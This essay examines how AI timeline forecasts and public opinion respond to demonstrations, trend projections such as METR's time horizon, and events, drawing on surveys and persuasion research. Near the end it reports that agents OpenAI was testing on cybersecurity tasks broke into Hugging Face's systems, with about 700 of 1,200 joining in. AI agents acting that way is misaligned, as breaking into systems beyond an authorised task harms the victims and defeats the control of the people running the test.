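AI Impacts published the 2024 survey in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024, so the date of 2042 doesn't reflect their reaction to the events of 2026. Only 10% of the 19,874 email invitations led to a response, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

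The date moved five years earlier in the survey after the 2023 one, whereas one might expect it to move later if excitement over ChatGPT had made the 2023 date too early. People who weigh evidence well should revise their forecasts in either direction about equally often, because they have already allowed for the changes they can foresee. All three revisions made the date earlier, which suggests that researchers had been slow to react. But three changes in one direction can easily happen by chance, and each survey had different respondents.

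### A salient report without vivid pictures

A report in November 2026 caused another sudden change in timelines, this time among professional AI forecasters. The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, publishes regular updates to its timelines. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

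On 5 November METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic is making progress. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that progress was about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on automated AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now all of the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

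METR's report contained estimates, not dramatic footage, so it was hardly vivid in Nisbett and Ross's sense. It was highly salient to people who forecast AI, though, and it may also have been strong evidence, because outside researchers with access to a company can provide more information than the company's own claims. But Anthropic limited that access by redacting the most important data. METR also would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the low end would justify a much smaller change in timelines than the high end.

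Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction, but that many were correcting an earlier failure to react. He argues that much of this change should have come months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing. He also worries that some people now go too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. People can make both mistakes if they ignore evidence that accumulates gradually and then overreact to the event that gets their attention.

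### The same questions for the public and experts

Researchers and professional forecasters know far more about AI than most people, so their reactions are a poor guide to lay users' timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events in general) the same questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey round of 20 April to 11 May 2026.

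Two of the questions were about METR's time horizon, which measures how long software tasks can get before AI systems fail too many of them. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it, and these questions used an 80% success rate as the threshold. Another question was about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

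| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expected impact by 2040, asked in mid-2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Expected impact by 2040, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

The first two rows give the median answer of each group, and the last two give averages for people who answered both times.

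The public expected nearly as much progress as experts did by the end of 2026 but much less after that. The longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, so the public's answer of 3 hours implied a doubling in about eight months. At that rate it would reach 8 hours around the end of 2027, a decade before the public's median date. Experts and superforecasters also expected progress to slow, though by much less. The two median answers may have come from different people, and progress could slow. But the public's dates resemble the guesses in the multiplication experiment, in which people underestimated how quickly growth compounds.

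The public's forecasts changed the least between the two rounds, by 0.07 points, compared with 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. They should have changed the most if striking events had the most influence on people who know least about AI. Of the experts and superforecasters who took part in both rounds, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

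This is evidence against the idea that each new release causes a large and lasting change in public expectations, but it has limits. The impact question is about how much AI will matter by 2040, not when it will reach a given ability. Two rounds nine months apart would also miss a change of mind that lasted only a few weeks, and many members of the public may never have seen the releases that impressed experts.

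The panel's dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) show how hard it is to compare timelines across surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happened. Superforecasters gave the same probability but expected agreement in 2047. AI Impacts' standard is harder to meet because it also includes physical tasks, yet researchers in its 2024 survey gave a 50% chance that AI would meet it by 2042.

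### Who was nearer the truth

Many predictions about AI, including those of experts, have turned out too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on the risks facing humanity, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions and discussed them over four months (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). One question was about AI achieving gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. AI systems did this in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

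The 2026 panel's year-end forecasts began to look low while the survey was still open. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast and close to those of the other two groups, with more than seven months of the year left.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This conclusion suits his March 2025 argument that AGI might well arrive by 2030, although he also counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow. The leaders' record over 18 months doesn't settle whether they are right about superintelligence. Murphy, Rosenberg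 and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings that superintelligence is imminent.

People who follow AI closely can predict some kinds of progress well. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the predictions that 421 people made for 2025 in a survey by AI Digest. The survey recruited respondents through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Respondents were much more likely than most people to expect rapid progress, and half thought high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030.

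| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 2%, then 24% with OpenAI's o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
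| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time people were making their forecasts. If this striking result had made them overexcited, they should have predicted too much progress on the tests where o3 did well. Their SWE-bench Verified forecast was 7 points too high, but their FrontierMath forecast was almost exact. They also underestimated progress on OSWorld and Cybench, and predicted about half the actual revenue.

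They overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of three. The availability heuristic could explain this, since people who think about AI every day may find it easy to imagine that everyone else will soon worry about it too. But the percentages were so small that some of them may have just picked a round number.

Accuracy in short-term forecasting is weak evidence of whose timeline is right. Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether high scores bring us much closer to a machine that can do everything.

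### Bias, learning and late learning

Surveys before and after a release can't show whether people overreacted, because a release gives people new evidence at the same time as it draws their attention. Let $b_0$ be a person's belief before the event, $b_1$ their belief afterwards, and $b^*$ the belief that the evidence justifies. Then

$$\underbrace{b_1-b_0}_{\text{observed change}}=\underbrace{b^*-b_0}_{\text{justified change}}+\underbrace{b_1-b^*}_{\text{bias}}$$

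Surveying the same people repeatedly measures how much their beliefs change, but not how much of that change is bias. In the earlier example, a rise from 20% to 33% contains no bias if the likelihood ratio is 2, and 10 percentage points of bias if it is 1.2. When different people answer each time, as in the AI Impacts surveys, the observed change also includes any difference between the two groups.

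Late learning complicates this further. Suppose someone has overlooked years of progress that should have raised their belief from 20% to 30%. They then see a showpiece with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which should raise it to 34%. If they jump from 20% to 33%, they have greatly overreacted to the showpiece, but their new belief is almost exactly right. Some of the researchers who shortened their timelines after ChatGPT may have been in this position, and Zvi's criticism of the forecasters in November 2026 assumes that they were.

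One way to measure how much an event should change people's beliefs is to ask them in advance what they would conclude from it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study about whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for a scenario in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. If that happens and the same forecasters raise their estimate to 40%, they will have reacted more strongly than they thought beforehand that they should. They might still have good reasons, such as details of the event that nobody foresaw.

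An experiment could isolate the effect of vividness more directly. Researchers would show half the participants a video of one real result, such as an agent writing a working program, and give the other half a plain written account of the same facts. Within each group, they would tell half that the agent succeeds nine times in ten and the other half that it succeeds once in fifty. Everyone would give three estimates of the chance that advanced AI will arrive within ten years: one before learning of the result, one immediately afterwards and one a month later, in case vividness matters only after a delay.

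If the video changed people's AI timelines more than the written account did, vividness would be the likely reason, provided the video revealed nothing that the text left out. If people reacted as strongly to one success in fifty attempts as to nine in ten, they would be ignoring the strength of the evidence. The researchers would need roughly 400 people per version to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about the size Blondé and Girandola found after excluding the most extreme experiments.

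None of the timeline surveys described here randomly assigned what people saw, and the vividness experiments in Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis did not measure beliefs about timelines. The claim that vivid AI events make people expect advanced AI too soon is therefore plausible but unproven. Where outcomes are known, experts, superforecasters and the public have more often expected too little progress than too much.

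## Demonstrations and projections as evidence and as persuasion

People form expectations about AI from demonstrations and projections. A demonstration shows that a system did a particular thing under particular conditions, as when a company films an agent building an app. A projection is a claim about future capability based on a trend, a model or a scenario, such as a forecast that AI will soon do month-long software projects. Either can persuade people more or less than its strength as evidence warrants.

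### From a demonstration to everyday use

The argument from a demonstration is short. The system did this and the conditions were representative, so it can do this in ordinary use.

Sometimes the system did not do quite what the audience saw. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to chat with a person who was drawing, moving cups and making hand gestures in front of a camera. In one scene the model appeared to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from the moving hand. According to Google's own explanation of how it made the video, the model had received still pictures of the hand and a typed prompt hinting that it was a game. A note with the video said that Google had cut delays and shortened the answers, but most viewers would still have thought they were watching a live conversation. Chatbots that respond to live video have since come out, so the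 episode does not show what current models can do.

If people suspect that a company staged a demonstration, the company can respond by publishing the exact prompts and unedited output, or by letting outsiders repeat the task. Shumer's account of the app that AI built for him didn't include the exact prompts and unedited output, or give outsiders a way to repeat the task.

A demonstration can show a genuine success and still be unrepresentative. If an agent completes a task in 2% of attempts, a team that tries 100 times has an 87% chance of recording at least one success, and the video will look the same as one of an agent that always succeeds. The team may also have used expert prompts, special tools or a model that most users can't get. Viewers need to know how many attempts the team made and under what conditions, but a short video rarely includes either.

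Some conclusions need only one success. Rare successes matter for dangerous abilities because an attacker who can try 100 times needs only one attempt to work, whereas someone who wants an agent to pay invoices needs almost every attempt to work. People say that AI "can" do something in both cases, but a demonstration that is enough to establish a danger may be very weak evidence of reliability.

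### METR's time horizon

A projection that AI will reach a certain level by a certain date needs more premises than a demonstration does: that some measure has grown at a certain rate, that the measure tracks what matters, and that the trend will continue. The best-known example uses METR's time horizon, usually at a 50% success rate rather than the 80% in the Forecasting Research Institute's questions.

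Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of mostly software tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, roughly along this curve:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $k$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as $t$ increases. When $t=h$, that chance is 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

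A 50% success rate is a low standard for most work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that tasks AI can do with 50% success today should be doable with 80% success in 14 months, or two doublings of the horizon. A model's 80% horizon is therefore about a quarter of its 50% horizon. This corresponds to $k=1$ in the formula, which makes the odds of success $h/t$. A model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks. To reach 99% success, or odds of 99 to 1, the tasks would have to be 99 times shorter than the horizon, or about ten minutes. This last figure is only rough because it extrapolates far from the middle of the curve. But a reader who takes "16 hours" to mean that the model can be trusted with two days' work, as a colleague might be, is overestimating its reliability.

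METR's figures for some well-known models show how fast the horizon has grown:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The GPT-5 figure may be somewhat high, because METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

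The last row is a lower bound because the model had reached the limit of what the test can measure. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need enough tasks that it fails. METR warns in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR also skips some releases and measures others late because its capacity is limited. A gap at the top of the chart therefore does not mean that progress has stopped.

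### How far to trust the trend

The measured rate of growth depends on the tasks and the starting date. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and estimated new horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out the others because they were no longer available, needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, or had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. Changing the test can create or hide a trend, but the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error.

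The choice of starting date made more difference. In the same results, the horizon doubled about every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

Errors in the growth rate matter much more than errors in the latest measurement. If the horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $m$ months it is

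$$h(m)=h_0\times 2^{m/d}$$

With a four-month doubling time, cutting every horizon by 20% delays a projection by less than six weeks. Changing the doubling time can move it by a year or more. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, starting from the results for Mythos Preview:

| Doubling time | At 50% success (from 16 hours) | At 80% success (from 3.1 hours) |
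|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 17 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 40 months |

All six figures come from the same model's results, and the longest wait is four times the shortest. A headline that gives only a date doesn't show which growth rate and success rate were chosen.

Critics can also doubt that the horizon reflects AI's abilities beyond the tested tasks. Kwa and colleagues predicted that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years if their results carry over to real software work. METR's own experiment with experienced developers gives some reason to doubt that they do, since AI slowed the developers down in early 2025 while measured horizons were rising. The time a task takes people also doesn't fully capture how uneven AI's abilities are. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI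 agents?*, AI still struggled with some simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics problems but quickly finished other tasks that would take people extremely long. A 16-hour horizon on software therefore doesn't mean that AI can do half of all tasks that take a person 16 hours.

The paper replies that the measure puts very different tasks on one scale and produces a strikingly clear trend, which suggests that the measure captures something real. That is a good reason to take the trend seriously for software, but a weaker reason to apply it to nursing or teaching.

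Even if a measure is sound, its past trend may not continue. Some of the recent speed-up may have come from developers spending a larger share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. That share can't exceed 100%, so this source of growth will run out. But the trend has continued through several changes in how developers train models, and AI now speeds up some of the research.

The evidence so far partly supports the projection. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised the longest horizon to about six hours a year later, and doubling every four months to just under 15 hours. METR measured at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, so the seven-month trend was too slow. Kwa and colleagues had noted that growth might have accelerated since 2024. The comparison is imperfect because METR changed its tasks in between, and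 one year of rapid growth doesn't guarantee that it will continue.

### Why people underestimate doubling

Many readers would underestimate the result even if they accepted every premise. Suppose the horizon has just risen from half an hour to one hour in four months. One reader expects it to keep doubling, and another expects it to keep gaining half an hour.

| Months from now | Doubling | Adding half an hour |
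|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 3 hours |
| 20 | 32 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 4 hours |

After four months, the estimate of a reader who adds is only half an hour too low, so the reader has little reason to change the method. After two years, the estimate is 60 hours too low.

People tend to underestimate exponential growth, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. In the classic experiment, *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000. Nine in ten people gave less than half the expected answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

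A later paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describes the error as a constant growth factor that is too small. If a series grows by a factor of $e^{b}$ at each step, people continue it with a factor of roughly $e^{\beta b}$, where $\beta$ is typically below 0.2. In the pollution series $b$ is 1, so the true factor is 2.72. With $\beta=0.2$, a person multiplies by only 1.22 each year and predicts about 400 instead of 22,000. Longer series didn't improve people's predictions, so another few years of METR measurements may not make lay readers any better at continuing the trend.

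The 1975 study is weak evidence on its own. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls it seriously flawed and treats it as a case of experienced researchers underestimating exponential growth themselves. Another problem is that a person who gives a low answer to this type of question may have continued the pattern correctly and then decided that pollution can't grow like that for long. Someone who expects AI progress to slow down may have reasoned the same way.

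Better evidence comes from an experiment that stated the growth rate. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities, to estimate how many people a disease would have infected after 30 days, given that it had infected 974 so far (*Intuition and exponential growth*, 2021). They told participants not to use calculators, and gave half of them the daily growth rate and the other half the doubling time.

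| | Told the growth rate | Told the doubling time | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | 5,000 | 15,000 | about 13,000 |
| Fast growth (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | 15,000 | 256,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Share who underestimated fast growth | 90% | 67% | |

The first two rows give the median answers. Being told the doubling time helped participants a lot, which is encouraging for METR's trend because it is usually stated as a doubling time. But two-thirds of those who were told it still guessed too low when growth was fast. Knowing about the bias didn't prevent it either, since more than 80% of participants in each group thought most of the others had guessed too low.

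Other ways of presenting growth can also help. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people made much smaller errors when the series ran downwards, and about a quarter of those who saw numbers gave the statistically correct answer. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that people underestimated most with ordinary linear charts, while their predictions from logarithmic charts, which show steady doubling as a straight line, were close to the correct values. None of these experiments involved AI. The simplest remedy for lay readers is probably to write out the numbers, as in the table above, so that they don't have to rely on intuition.

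Correcting the bias can also change what people want governments to do. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* underestimated the growth in coronavirus cases over the previous five days by 45.7%. Those whose misperception the researchers corrected became more supportive of distancing. Faster growth of the virus was a clear reason for stricter measures, but faster AI progress has no such obvious policy implication. One person may conclude that governments should slow it down, and another that their country must stay ahead.

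### Stories against statistics

Demonstrations and projections are in some ways like stories and statistics, so research on persuasion gives a rough idea of how each might work. Stories are somewhat persuasive. Across 37 results from 7,376 people, exposure to a story had an average correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that matched it. The average correlation was 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, though the behaviour figure is based on only five results. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a shift of about 0.35 standard deviations, close to the average effect of vivid messages on attitudes.

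Those figures measure the effect of a story but don't compare it with the effect of statistics. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* combined experiments that made this comparison and found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than narratives did, while narratives had more influence on intentions. The paper's explanation is that beliefs and attitudes depend more on thinking, and intentions more on feeling.

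Another meta-analysis, of 14 studies, found that stories had a greater effect than non-narrative messages on attitudes as well as intentions, both immediately and later, but found no difference for beliefs. The comparison included non-narrative messages of all kinds. A plain argument without figures may be less persuasive than good statistics, which could explain the disagreement about attitudes.

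Environmental messages more closely resemble warnings about the future. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that narratives increased perceived risk and intention to act, and that video strengthened the effect on perceived risk. Statistics affected attitudes only under some conditions, and worked better when they were about the audience's own area.

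If these results carry over to AI, a film of an agent at work might make people more likely to try it or to sign a petition, while METR's chart would do more to change their estimates. But the comparison is loose, because a video of an agent fixing a program may have no characters or plot, and some projections are told as stories. Researchers have studied filmed stories extensively, and Groves and Green drew on 377 findings from 77 experiments with radio, television and film, but there is no comparable body of research on recorded AI demonstrations.

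The closest evidence, from experiments in which people watched an AI tool's results, suggests that they react cautiously. In the diagram study by Anthis and colleagues, the average bids imply that people who had seen the tool succeed nine times in ten put its success rate at 54%, while those who had seen it succeed five times in ten put it at 42%. Their estimates differed by only 12 points when the tool's performance differed by 40, though the bids also partly reflected people's confidence in themselves. The study measured beliefs about one tool, so it doesn't show whether a striking demonstration changes what people expect of AI in ten years.

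### Messages about AI risk

Experiments on messages about AI have mostly focused on its dangers rather than its general abilities. They measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse. A person may believe that a catastrophe is likely without thinking about it much, worry about it without wanting any particular law, or support a law while caring more about rent.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, conducted between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

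Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the study's many hypotheses. These changes are small, though participants read very little. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome, so their answers could reflect beliefs about ability, probability or both.

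The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Worry that they might do so had prompted the study. Whichever headlines they had read, people rated AI as more capable of causing these harms than of causing catastrophe, and more likely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, but their article reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact, so it does not show that alarming headlines increase support for regulation.

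A longer and more personal message seems to have had a larger effect on newcomers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that largely unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

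| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates. This could be because people learn most from arguments they haven't heard, or because newcomers are easier to sway. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody knows which estimates are right.

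It has other weaknesses, several of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. There was no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title. The forty people who answered only the first survey may have been less impressed than those who stayed for the second. People may also have given higher figures because they had just heard one of the two researchers argue for them. The decline among experts came from two people.

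*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave short readings to people with at least a master's-level understanding of machine learning or a year of relevant work. The readings did not significantly change their beliefs, including the priority they gave AI. This fits the pattern at Harvard, although a short text and an hour-long event are very different treatments.

Changing people's beliefs about AI also does not necessarily change their political priorities. In a July 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Respondents could agree with that statement without weighing AI against other problems. When the Seismic Foundation, a group that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, AI came low on their list of important problems,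 behind war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), including researchers from the foundation, then tested which messages might move people to act. In their sample of 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers were looking for messages that would mobilise the public, not for accurate ones. They recommend stories of present-day harm partly because these come easily to mind, however rare the harm is. A campaign that follows their advice could win support for regulation while leaving people with a less accurate idea of how common a problem is.

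### A scenario, a test result and a break-in

Events since 2025 offer examples outside the laboratory, but their effects are hard to determine without a control group. If support for regulation was already rising by one point a month, a three-point rise in the three months after an event is no evidence that the event had an effect.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo and colleagues, tells a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence within a few years. As a projection in narrative form, it might have had the advantages of both, but according to Trippenbach and colleagues, it drew brief media attention and no lasting public engagement. They note that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. They attribute the weak response to *AI 2027*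 partly to exponential growth bias, which makes such a scenario feel unrealistic.

They did not test that explanation. Most people may never have read the scenario, and some who did may have understood the growth it describes but doubted it would happen. Flat search figures also don't rule out an effect on a small but influential audience, such as officials or AI researchers.

In July 2025, after *AI 2027* came out, the US government published an AI Action Plan that favoured rapid development, contrary to the scenario's message. Nobody would conclude that the scenario caused the plan, since President Trump had ordered it in January, before the scenario appeared. People are less likely to check whether a policy was already under way when it moves in the direction that a message recommended.

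METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview both demonstrated the model's ability and added a new point to a trend. METR published it on 8 May 2026, three days before the Forecasting Research Institute closed its survey of the public and experts, so the survey provides little evidence of the result's effect. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who follow such results closely, reported in August that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

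In April, the forecasters had already estimated that horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months. The result was close to what that rate implied, so they had little reason to change their minds, even if they found it convincing. METR's test also could not distinguish a horizon of 16 hours from a much longer one, which would have been more surprising. The size of their reaction is therefore little evidence of how persuasive capability results are in general.

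In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. The break-in was not intended as a demonstration, and OpenAI had no reason to stage such an embarrassing event, so suspicions about publicity videos don't apply. But it involved large numbers of agents in a security test, so it is little guide to how an ordinary chatbot will handle everyday requests.

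OpenAI then said on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the company. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The next day an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating AI companies.

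Of the four events, Hawley's investigation has the clearest link to the break-in, since it was about the break-in itself. The other three also look like consequences when placed in that order, but their links are less clear. Axios reports that the commission's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The reason for OpenAI's pause is uncertain because the company had said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its next model had reached a critical level of capability. The accord came after further incidents and after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down.

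The effect on public opinion is even harder to determine. The Pew survey of February 2026 and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of that spring both ended before July. A survey already running when the news broke would be more useful, because researchers could compare people who answered in the days before with similar people who answered in the days after. They could ask separately how capable people think AI agents are, how worried they are and which laws they would support. Asking the same questions some months later would show whether any change lasted.
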